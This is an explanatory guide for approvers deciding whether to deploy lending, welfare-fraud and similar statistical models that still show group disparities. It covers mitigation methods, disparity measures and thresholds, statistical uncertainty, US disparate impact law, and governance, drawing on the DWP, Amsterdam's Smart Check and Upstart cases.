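# Deciding whether to deploy a model that may still be biased

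## The decision to deploy and the terms it needs

Lenders, welfare agencies and police forces use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, whose benefit claim needs checking and where officers should patrol. These models often give different results for different groups, such as men and women, or citizens and foreigners. Developers can reduce these differences but rarely eliminate them, so someone in the organisation must decide whether to use the model anyway.

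The approver is the person or body with authority to decide whether to deploy the model, and the sign-off is the recorded decision to go ahead, with or without conditions. By this point the developers have usually tried mitigation, which means changing the data, the training or the decision thresholds to shrink the differences between groups. They are left with a disparity, which is a measured difference in outcomes or errors, whether or not it is unfair. Residual bias is disparity that remains after mitigation and has no justification. People who agree on the size of a disparity often disagree about whether it is bias, and the approver may have to act before they reach agreement.

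In 2025, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had to decide whether to keep using a model that scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. The model refers the riskiest requests to an employee as possible fraud. DWP reported in its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), that the model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals. Employees then refused the referred requests of both groups at nearly the same rate. DWP judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running, and committed to retraining it.

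Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city found that the model wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background, corrected it, and tried it on live applications in the summer of 2023. New biases appeared and the model performed poorly, so the city shelved it that November. The fullest public analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the city's code and documents.

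### Where mitigation acts

Developers can intervene before, during or after training, a division that the UK's data protection regulator, ICO (2023), also uses in its guidance.

Some methods for reducing bias change the data before training. Amsterdam reweighted its records of past investigations. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, the city gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link between a non-Western background and suspicion in the data used to retrain the model. Any standard learning method can use data reweighted in this way.

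During training, developers change the learning procedure to account for disparity as well as error. Upstart, a US lending platform, adopted one such technique, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses the disparities in the first and feeds the result back. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), such methods typically give the best trade-off between fairness and utility (what the organisation gains from the model) because they optimise for both together.

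After training, developers can change how the organisation uses the model's scores without changing the model. Smart Check sent applications scoring above 0.56 to investigators. A higher cut-off for groups the model wrongly flagged too often would have narrowed the gap in wrongful flags without retraining. But the law may prohibit this. In US credit, a separate cut-off for each race would be explicit differential treatment, which the fair lending statutes prohibit.

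Legal caution also limits what US lenders try earlier in the process. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the industry. Of the interviewees who described a mitigation method, most named "drop-one" analysis, which means removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Several of them thought it inadequate for modern models. An approver who hears that a team has already tried mitigation therefore has reason to ask which method it used, because a wider search might remove a disparity that remains after drop-one analysis.

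### Two ways to measure what is left

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) compares how often two groups get the favourable outcome. If a lender approves 40% of the applicants in one group and 50% in the comparison group, the AIR is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and organisations differ on how far below 1 is too far. DWP calculates its "relative likelihood" the same way, but for an unfavourable outcome, referral for suspected fraud, so a figure above 1 is the concern. The choice of outcome changes the ratio. In the lending example, the refusal rates are 60% and 50%, so comparing refusals instead of approvals gives 1.20 instead of 0.80.

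An AIR does not measure whether the decisions were correct, so an approver also needs error rates. The most important one in fraud detection is the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the trait sought whom the model flags anyway. In Lighthouse Reports' figures for Amsterdam's first model, about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants had applications that warranted no investigation, and the model flagged about 18 of those 40. About 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants had such applications, and the model flagged about 14 of those 53. The exact false positive rates are 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% for Dutch applicants.

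The same predictions yield other measures too:

| Measure for Amsterdam's first model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who warranted no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

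The model disadvantages non-Dutch applicants on the first three lines and Dutch applicants on the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure, reasoning that this spreads the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups.

### Why a disparity survives mitigation

Leaving group membership out of the model does not solve the problem. None of Smart Check's 15 inputs referred explicitly to gender or racial background, but other facts about a person can stand in for these. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK looked into possible nationality bias in the DWP model. It closed the matter with no further action, partly because DWP had shown that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model".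 That assurance concerns the model's inputs, so it does not rule out the ratio of 2.27 in its outputs.

A deeper difficulty is that groups differ in their recorded outcomes. A model that learns from repayment records will predict more defaults for a group with more recorded defaults, and a more accurate model will match the recorded difference more closely. Some of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied think the recorded difference is enough to justify the difference in predictions. One institution compared the model's predicted default rates with each group's historical rates, and considered the fair lending risk low if the model did not widen the gap between groups.

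But records can carry the bias of the process that produced them. The ICO gives the example of predictive policing models trained on arrest records, which may be racially biased. Amsterdam's training data came from past investigations, in which caseworkers may have been more likely to label a foreigner's application as suspect, and the city admitted that the labels left room for subjective judgement. An approver cannot tell from the disparity figures alone how much of a gap is a real difference and how much comes from the way people were treated before.

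There is a mathematical proof that when groups differ in their recorded rates, a model generally cannot treat them equally on every measure of fairness at once. Amsterdam's reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates but substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken. An approver can therefore almost always find a measure on which the model still looks unfair, and often one on which it looks fine. The ICO advises organisations to document which measure they chose and why, preferably from the start of the project.

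Helping one group can also hurt another. Smart Check was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the correction for nationality made this worse. US lenders have to consider many groups, and some of the practitioners in Black and colleagues' study called the difficulty of reducing disparities for all of them together the "train-crash" problem. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart's model under an agreement with two advocacy groups, explained in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) that it would not recommend an alternative that was fairer to one protected group if it created a significant new disparity for another.

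A correction can also fail outside the data the team tested it on. In Amsterdam's live pilot, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. One known weakness was that more than half of the training records were labeled "investigation worthy", while the old process had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

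Finally, some disparities go undetected because nobody holds the data. DWP requires a response rate of at least 70% before it analyses a protected characteristic, but too few of the claimants its model referred answered the optional equality questionnaire. The only legally protected characteristic it could test was age, which it could work out from dates of birth. Its assessment therefore contains no result for race or disability. US lenders can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but they have no comparable method for most other characteristics.

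### Disparate impact and the less discriminatory alternative

US discrimination law provides a framework for deciding when a disparity is unlawful, and much of this field's vocabulary comes from it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Disparate treatment occurs when the decision-maker discriminates deliberately or uses the protected characteristic itself.

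Courts generally apply a test in three steps. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out who must show what in an employment case, and Relman Colfax describes the same allocation for credit:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) exists: another model or practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

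The first step, showing a disparity, is often easy to meet. Relman Colfax reports that in its experience it is "not unusual" for a credit model to have a significant disparity for at least one protected group, and that such a finding does not by itself establish a violation. Under the monitor's method, however, the finding obliges the lender to look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). A careful lender works through all three questions itself before launch and compares any alternative with a baseline, the model already in use or proposed.

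A less discriminatory alternative can exist because of model multiplicity, which means that many different models can predict an outcome about equally well while selecting different individuals. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that some of these models will have more disparate impact than others. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that a company can hardly call its own model "necessary" if reasonable effort would have found a better one. On that view, the search for alternatives belongs to the second step as well as the third, and more of the burden of searching falls on the company.

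Relman Colfax is less optimistic about how much bias can be reduced without losing performance. In its experience, the alternatives often score somewhat worse than the baseline because developers tuned the baseline to the same metric used to compare them. Whether an LDA is acceptable therefore often depends on whether it must perform exactly as well as the baseline or only well enough. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on this point.

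The test's legal standing is in dispute. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the consumer finance regulator has removed it from its credit rule, and that two organisations are challenging the removal in court.

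### What the approver can choose

The decision can look like a yes or a no, but an approver usually has more room than that:

- Deploy the model as it stands and accept the disparity.
- Deploy it with limits, such as a short pilot or a restricted set of cases. OMB, the White House budget office, exempts pilots by US federal agencies from its minimum risk practices if they are small and brief, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible.
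- Gather more data first. Amsterdam ran its first model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.
- Retrain the model, with newer data or further mitigation.
- Change supplier, if the model came from outside. ICO suggests asking vendors which demographic groups the training data covered and what fairness testing they have done.
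- Keep the existing process while the work goes on.
- Abandon the project.

Organisations combine these. DWP chose to deploy and retrain together, while Amsterdam gathered data, retrained, ran a pilot and then gave up.

The existing process deserves the same scrutiny as the model because it has its own disparities. Amsterdam's caseworkers, working without an algorithm, wrongly investigated women more often than men. In explaining its reasons for the pilot, the City of Amsterdam argued that the corrected model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was a sensible comparison, even though the pilot went badly. The old process may also be more burdensome for everyone. Before DWP had its model, all Universal Credit claimants had to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance, according to the department's *Universal Credit Advances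 Model* entry in a public register of algorithms.

### Sign-off is different from reviewing a case

DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard" of its system. An employee looks at every request that the model refers and decides whether to pay, so each review checks only one output. The employee does not see the risk score or know whether the referral came from the model or from a control sample. This helps to keep the judgement independent, but it also means the employee cannot see patterns across referrals. The person who approves deployment sees rates for whole groups but no individual claims.

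Good work by caseworkers cannot make up for a poor decision to deploy, because they act only after the model has selected whom to refer. DWP's model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals proved correct only 0.58 times as often. Even if caseworkers approve every legitimate request, older claimants still go through the extra check more often and with less justification. At DWP the typical harm to a legitimate claimant is small, a median delay of one day. In Amsterdam an investigator could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, so much of the harm to an honest applicant would come from the human review itself.

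Some governments set separate requirements for human involvement in decisions and for approval of the system to operate. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in April 2023, a human must make the final decision in each case at the higher impact levels. At these levels the system also needs approval from the head of the department or, at the highest level, from the Treasury Board. OMB has similar rules for US agencies. A use of AI can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the individual decisions, and a high-impact use needs an independent review before an official accepts the risk.

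## When a remaining disparity is large and certain enough to matter

An approver who receives a disparity figure needs to know whether the disparity is due to chance, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether anything justifies it. Statistics can largely settle whether it is due to chance, but someone has to choose the threshold at which it matters. Judging whether it is justified requires facts the developers may not have, such as whether the training records were fair.

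It is easy to confuse how large a disparity is with how certain it is, because "statistically significant" sounds like "important". Even a trivial gap is statistically significant with enough data, and a serious gap is not if there is too little.

### Is the disparity real?

Suppose a lender tests a model on past applications, and the model approves 45% of one group and 50% of another. With 200 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on that 5-point gap is about 10 points, so the true gap could plausibly range from 15 points against the first group to 5 points in its favour. With 20,000 people in each group, the margin is about 1 point, so the true gap is probably between 4 and 6 points.

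The margin comes from this formula, where p is a group's approval rate and n is the number of people tested in it:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many people make it only ten times smaller. The lender would need about 765 people in each group to distinguish a 5-point gap from zero. Adding people only to the larger group helps little. With 200 people in the first group and 20,000 in the second, the margin is still about 7 points.

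In its review of Upstart's model, Relman Colfax used the "two-standard-deviation" test for approval rates. A gap counts as statistically significant if it is more than twice the standard deviation expected from chance alone. The 5-point gap is about one standard deviation with 200 people per group, and about ten with 20,000.

A gap that fails this test may still be real. With 200 people per group, the result is compatible with both no gap and a 15-point gap, so the approver has learned very little. The US employment discrimination regulator's guidelines on hiring tests (EEOC, 2024) suggest what to do when the numbers are too small to be reliable. An agency may look at the procedure's results over a longer period, or at its results when others used it in the same way under similar circumstances.

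An audit that compares many groups on many measures is likely to find a disparity where none exists. Even if a model treated everyone alike, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one "significant" disparity 64% of the time. One marginal result out of twenty is therefore weak evidence, though it becomes much stronger if the same disparity appears again the next quarter.

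### Is it large?

The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, from the hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate (an adverse impact ratio, or AIR, below 0.80).

The EEOC text does not make 0.80 a safe harbour. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions put off applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant.

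These exceptions matter because the ratio alone is unreliable in small samples. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule misses many real cases and wrongly flags fair practices a substantial fraction of the time. Suppose 50 people from each of two groups take a test. If the true pass rate is 50% in both groups, the observed ratio will fall below 0.80 by chance about a quarter of the time. If the true pass rates are 37.5% and 50%, a ratio of 0.75, the observed ratio will be 0.80 or higher about 40% of the time.

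The rule has also lost much of its federal backing. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination. According to the Justice Department's announcement, the guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, on July 31 according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC plans to rescind them too. National Law Review reported that final action on the interpretive parts was projected for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

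However, the opinion does not change the statute or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. An employer that stops measuring a disparity because the federal guideline is going away could still be sued over it.

#### The stricter threshold in lending

In lending, Relman Colfax treated an AIR below 0.90 as practically significant, meaning the disparity is large enough to matter. It chose that threshold because many financial institutions already used it internally, but no law requires it. It argued that lending warrants a stricter threshold than the hiring rule because a lender can change a model's inputs, rebuild it and measure the effect with some precision. It is much harder to know whether a different hiring test would be valid or would narrow the gap, so searching for one makes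 sense only when the disparity is larger.

The AIR works for yes-or-no decisions. For outcomes on a scale, such as interest rates, Relman Colfax used the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of the outcome across everyone. It used a threshold of 0.30, again taken from common practice. If one group pays 22% interest on average and another 20%, and the standard deviation across all borrowers is 8 points, the SMD is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. This is below the threshold, but the difference would cost a borrower about $370 over a three-year loan of $10,000. Because the SMD measures a gap relative to the spread of outcomes, a gap that customers would notice can fall below the threshold in a market where prices vary widely.

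The AIR has a similar weakness. A model that approves 90% of one group and 98% of another has an AIR of 0.92 and passes both thresholds, but refuses the first group five times as often. An approver should look at the underlying rates as well as the ratio.

The ratio is also uncertain because those rates are. In the earlier example of 45% and 50%, the AIR is exactly 0.90. With 200 people per group, its 95% range runs from about 0.73 to 1.11. Even with 20,000 people per group, the range is 0.88 to 0.92, so the lender could be sure that a gap exists and still not know which side of the threshold the ratio falls on.

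#### What a threshold is for

US courts disagree about whether a disparity must be large as well as statistically significant to count in a discrimination case. Regulators have not set a numerical threshold for lenders. One engineer told Black and colleagues that as long as a lender's testing is reasonable, there is no "black and white, right or wrong, answer".

A threshold is still useful, partly because it stops a trivial harm to one group from blocking a real improvement for another. Relman Colfax describes a hypothetical alternative model that raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If any significant worsening ruled a model out, the lender would have to reject this one. With a threshold of 0.90, the lender could accept it because the AIR for women remains well above 0.90. But a threshold also means that a small drop can rule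 out a model if it crosses the threshold. Under the same method, Relman Colfax would not recommend a model that lowered the AIR for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to below 0.90, however much it helped Black applicants.

Upstart's results show how much the choice of measure and date matters. For the first quarter of 2021, the monitor, Relman Colfax, found lower approval rates for Black applicants and for women, but only the approval-rate ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some disparities in interest rates, all below an SMD of 0.30. The disparity for Black applicants in the model's raw risk scores was also below 0.30 that quarter, but the monitor found a practically significant one when it repeated the analysis on third-quarter data.

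A lender's policies can also affect whether a disparity appears in approvals or in prices. Relman Colfax notes that a bank with a low maximum interest rate refuses more people, so a disparity is likely to appear in its approvals. A bank with a high maximum approves more of the same applicants but charges them higher prices, so the disparity appears in its prices instead. The person deciding whether to deploy the model could miss that disparity by checking only approvals.

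### Combining size and certainty

If a gap is large but uncertain, the approver has to decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for this. They define "statistical actionability" as the degree to which the evidence justifies intervening in a particular setting. Their rule takes four inputs:

- the observed gap;
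- the estimated probability that the true gap exceeds a chosen threshold;
- the width of the confidence interval;
- a count of relevant cases in the affected group.

It then gives one of four recommendations. "Mitigate" means the evidence is strong and reliable enough to intervene now. "Collect data" means the gap may be important but there is too little evidence. "Monitor" means there is a possible concern that does not yet justify either response, and "no action" means the evidence does not support intervening. How much evidence is enough depends on the setting, including the cost of a correction and how easily the organisation could reverse it.

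To test the rule, Fan and Wang needed correct answers to score it against, and no data set records whether a disparity ought to have led to a correction. They built a reference by resampling. They kept the trained model fixed, redrew the evaluation data many times with replacement, and recalculated the fairness figures each time. A recommendation that kept recurring counted as well supported. They then compared five rules in simulations, using a cost function that penalised missed bias more heavily than false alarms:

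| Rule, from cheapest to costliest | Average cost | Missed bias | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical actionability | 0.966 | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Act on the observed gap alone | 1.195 | 16.1% | 37.4% |
| Act on a practical threshold alone | 1.395 | 30.1% | 29.4% |
| Mitigate every time | 1.505 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Act on the confidence interval alone | 1.624 | 44.8% | 22.7% |

The rule that relied on the confidence interval alone had the highest cost. It missed almost half of the bias and did worse than correcting everything. Organisations that dismiss any disparity that is not clearly significant risk the same result. The combined rule cost 19.2% less than acting on the gap alone. Its error rates fell by much more, which suggests that the average cost also includes other things, such as waiting for data.

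The percentages are more useful for ranking the rules than for predicting error rates in practice. A rule that always mitigates cannot miss bias in the usual sense, yet the table lists its missed-bias rate as 0.5%, so the paper must define a miss differently.

Fan and Wang also adjusted the rule's thresholds and tried it in five new simulated settings. In four of them, including imbalanced groups and rare outcomes, its decision loss was within 2% of the best achievable reference. In the fifth, where real bias was very rare, the loss was 54.5% above it because the rule delayed action too long while evidence was gathered. The rule still did better than acting on the gap alone in all five settings. But rare and serious bias is what an approver would most want to catch, and Fan and Wang accept that such cases may need a precautionary policy instead.

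Acting on the gap alone would have meant mitigation in 32 of 38 fairness audits of standard benchmark data. The rule kept that recommendation in only 8 of those 32, changed 20 to "collect data" and changed 4 to "monitor". An approver who adopted the rule would therefore often have to wait under it. Waiting leaves the old process in place if the model is not yet in use, but if the model is already running, people remain exposed to the disparity while the evidence accumulates. The approver has to weigh that difference, because the size of the gap and its margin of error are the same in both cases.

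The main limit is that the reference measures only stability. If a recommendation survives resampling, the data support it consistently, but Fan and Wang say this does not make it morally or legally correct. If the records are biased in the same direction throughout, every resample will reproduce the bias.

### Why equal error rates can be impossible

Deciding whether a disparity is unjustified is harder, partly because some gaps follow from arithmetic. To see why, we need two more measures. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait the model looks for. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags.

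Take a fraud model with a precision of 50% and a recall of 60% in both groups, which looks like equal treatment. Suppose that 20% of group A and 10% of group B have committed fraud:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Committed fraud | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those) | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged (as many again, since precision is 50%) | 120 | 60 |
| Innocent | 800 | 900 |
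| False positive rate | 120 ÷ 800 = 15% | 60 ÷ 900 = 6.7% |

An innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to face a wrongful flag, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the model catches the same share of fraud in each. The general formula is:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

The base rate is the share of a group with the trait. If base rates differ between groups, a model with equal precision and equal recall across those groups must have different false positive rates, except in extreme cases such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

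The developers could equalise the false positive rates, but they would have to give up some recall or precision. To bring group A's rate down to 6.7% while keeping precision at 50%, they would have to cut recall in that group from 60% to about 27%, so the model would miss most of the fraud there. They could instead let the model flag more innocent people in group B until that group's rate also reached 15%. If recall stayed the same, precision in group B would fall to about 31%. They could not keep precision at 50%, because the model would be flagging 135 innocent people and would have to catch as many fraudsters, but the group has only 100.

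An approver can use the formula to see how much of a gap comes from the base rates. When the base rates are 11% and 10% instead of 20% and 10%, the false positive rates differ by less than one percentage point. A large gap between groups with similar base rates therefore suggests that the model works better for one group than the other.

In Amsterdam's data for its first welfare model, for example, about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones warranted investigation. If the model had had the same precision and recall for both groups, those base rates would have produced a false positive rate of about 43% for non-Dutch applicants. The actual rate was 44%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. Precision and recall were both higher for non-Dutch applicants, but their effects on the false positive rate almost cancelled out. So whether the gap was bias depends almost entirely on whether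 the 60% and 47% figures were accurate.

### Is a disparity that matches the records a bias?

Some lenders reason that when two groups have defaulted at different rates, a disparity in the model's predictions comes from society, and correcting the model would only hide it. To make the predictions equal, a lender would have to overstate one group's risk or understate the other's. It would then refuse or overcharge people who would have repaid, or lend to people who are likely to default, which harms those borrowers too. National Mortgage News quotes a similar reply from Upstart, which called approval disparities for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". Upstart still said that it would keep working with its monitor to improve the model.

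The argument depends on the records being accurate, and they may not be. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups have committed fraud, and investigators check a random 30% of one group and 15% of the other. They will find fraud in 3% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. If the developers treat everyone who wasn't checked as innocent, the records will show twice as much fraud in the first group, and a model that reproduces this difference will look accurate. The developers could avoid this by comparing only the people whom investigators checked. But that works only if the checks were random, which is one reason to keep a random control sample, as the DWP does.

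Records can also be incomplete. A lender knows whether an applicant repaid only if it made the loan. If it used to refuse most applicants from one group, its repayment records for that group cover only the few it accepted, who may be very different from those it refused. The resulting error could go in either direction, and more data on approved borrowers would not reveal it.

A match between averages is also a weak test of how a model treats individuals. If a model assigned every member of a group that group's average default rate, its average prediction would match the records perfectly, but it couldn't tell safe borrowers from risky ones within the group. A lender that relies on historical default rates, like the one in Black and colleagues' study, would need a further test to rule this out, such as checking whether the model separates safe borrowers from risky ones about equally well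 within each group.

Even if the records are accurate, a less discriminatory alternative may exist. Relman Colfax measured disparities without adjusting for creditworthiness because the adjustment can hide a disparity that the lender could have avoided.

The claim that a matching disparity is not bias is therefore fairly strong when the organisation does not decide the outcome, such as a missed payment, and observes it for nearly everyone. The claim is weak when the organisation's own staff produced the label, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did. An approver can ask who decided what went into the record and whom it leaves out.

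### When group membership is missing or estimated

All of these calculations depend on the organisation knowing who belongs to which group. US lenders usually don't know this outside mortgages, so they estimate it. For Upstart, Relman Colfax used estimates of sex based on first names, assigning a person to a sex only if the probability based on official name records was at least 80%. Age came from the date of birth.

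The usual method for estimating race and national origin is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address. Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, so the odds are 1 to 1. If a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 4 to 1, and the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 80%. In the monitor's analysis, the applicant would count as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The alternative is to assign people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off.

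Errors in estimated group membership tend to make a disparity look smaller if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the true approval rates are 42.5% and 50%, an AIR of 0.85, and one in five people in each estimated group really belongs to the other. The measured rates will be 44% and 48.5%, an AIR of 0.91, so the model will appear to meet a threshold of 0.90 that it actually fails. Adding more applicants would narrow the margin of error around 0.91 but would not bring the estimate closer to 0.85.

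But BISG's errors may well be related to the outcome. Its estimates are most certain for people who live in segregated neighbourhoods. If these people are poorer than members of the same group who live elsewhere, and lenders refuse them more often, the method can exaggerate the disparity. An estimated AIR well below the threshold is still a good reason to investigate, but one just above it offers little reassurance, so the approver should ask how the result changes under a different method of estimation.

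Relman Colfax did not test for disparities affecting American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants because the estimates for these groups were too poor to use. Other gaps in testing come from a lack of effort. An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly tested for race and sex, and were "not very interested" in working out how to test for other protected characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied.

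When an organisation has no usable data on a group, as with most protected characteristics at the DWP, the approver can conclude nothing about disparities affecting that group. The sign-off should record the group as "not tested", since "no disparity found" would imply that a test was done. A voluntary survey can help, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't, so a low response rate leaves the results in doubt even if many people answer.

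The EEOC guidelines go further and sometimes count missing data against an employer. If the employer failed to keep the required records and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market, agencies may infer that the selection process had an adverse impact. This gives employers a reason to collect the data. Where no such duty exists, companies can have a reason not to collect it. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could expose a company to more legal risk.

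## Who reviews the model and who has the last word

The people who measure a disparity often have no power to act on it. In US lending, where companies have probably run fairness programmes longer than in any other field, a specialist team usually advises and a business executive decides. Hospitals, federal agencies and technology companies divide the work differently, which affects how easily someone can deploy a model over a reviewer's objection.

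Most of what outsiders know about lenders' internal reviews comes from Black and colleagues. They approached more than 100 practitioners, partly through their own contacts, and 35 people from dozens of organisations took part. The researchers asked engineers about techniques and measures, and lawyers about how discrimination law shaped the testing. One researcher coded each transcript and another checked the interpretation.

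A study like this can show how a review works and where it fails, but not how common each practice is. The sample includes nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and some interviewees may have made their employer's programme sound better than it was. The interviews took place before the consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from its credit rule.

### One model's path through a lender

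Suppose a large US bank builds a new model to decide personal loan applications. Practice varies a lot between institutions, but a mature programme would take the model through roughly these stages.

The bank first gives the model a risk rating, which determines how much testing it gets. The more directly a model affects customers, the higher its rating. A model that approves or prices loans gets a full disparate impact analysis, while one that only helps plan staffing might get a quick check. If the bank rates a model too low, the mistake is easy to miss later, because nobody may ever compare the model's results across groups.

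Reviewers then remove protected characteristics from the input variables, ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and measure whether any is correlated closely enough with a protected characteristic to act as a proxy. Some institutions keep colour-coded lists in which red variables are prohibited, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. Reviewers who check variables one at a time can miss a combination of acceptable inputs that together reveal a person's group.

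Next, a team with access to estimated race and other group data measures the disparity in the model's decisions. If the disparity exceeds the bank's threshold, the bank looks for a less discriminatory alternative. A few institutions build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform almost as well as the baseline. One engineer described a firm that budgeted for a certain number of alternatives and treated the result as evidence that it could not have done better. That number matters because a firm can report "no viable alternative found" after searching 20 models or 5,000.

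If the bank still wants to launch a model with a disparity, its staff write a business justification, and an executive then decides whether to approve the launch. One vendor told Black and colleagues that the justification describes the model, its variables, its performance and the test results. It also records whether the search found any viable alternatives and, if so, why the bank did or did not adopt them.

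The bank monitors the model after launch. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, advises banks to keep checking whether a model performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. But it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it and never measure the disparity again. The approver should therefore make repeat disparity tests a condition of the sign-off.

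### Advice that executives can decline

Several of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said the business side of the company decides whether to accept a disparity, weighing the cost of reducing it against the cost of a possible violation and the profit from going ahead. One engineer described the fair lending team as a legal adviser whose advice an executive may ignore. Company policy allows the executive to decide that an alternative is not worth its cost, and the company then carries the legal risk.

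The business side also decides what counts as a viable alternative, including how much performance it is willing to lose. Companies rarely have a fixed rule for this. Staff responsible for the model's accuracy and staff responsible for fair lending argue over each case, and one vendor described the question as a major source of frustration.

Since fairness staff cannot insist, they have to persuade. Some point to a recent settlement at another lender to argue that their own company should raise its standards. One lawyer described asking colleagues, "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?"

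There are reasonable arguments for letting an executive decide. Somebody has to weigh the disparity against the model's other advantages and disadvantages, and a fairness team that isn't accountable for lost business might reject useful models. But the executive considers what a disparity costs the company, while much of the harm falls on the applicants.

### Why examinations matter more than lawsuits

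The regulators that enforce US fair lending law can examine banks routinely, even when they don't suspect discrimination. If examiners find weaknesses, they can tell the bank to fix them and escalate to formal enforcement if it doesn't. In employment, the regulator relies almost entirely on complaints. Complaints are a poor way to discover a biased model, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and doesn't know how the model treats everyone else.

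The interviewees were clear that examinations influenced their work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said their institution searched for alternatives and documented the search mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and did not expect insurers to start unless required to. Although this is testimony about motives, it is fairly credible because it does not flatter the companies.

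It also means the programmes depend on regulators staying interested. Black and colleagues report that even before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its credit rule, it said in a memo that it would not assess bias based solely on statistical evidence. In their view, this essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact. Lenders can still face lawsuits, because courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still prohibits disparate impact, but lawsuits were already the weaker motive for running the programmes.

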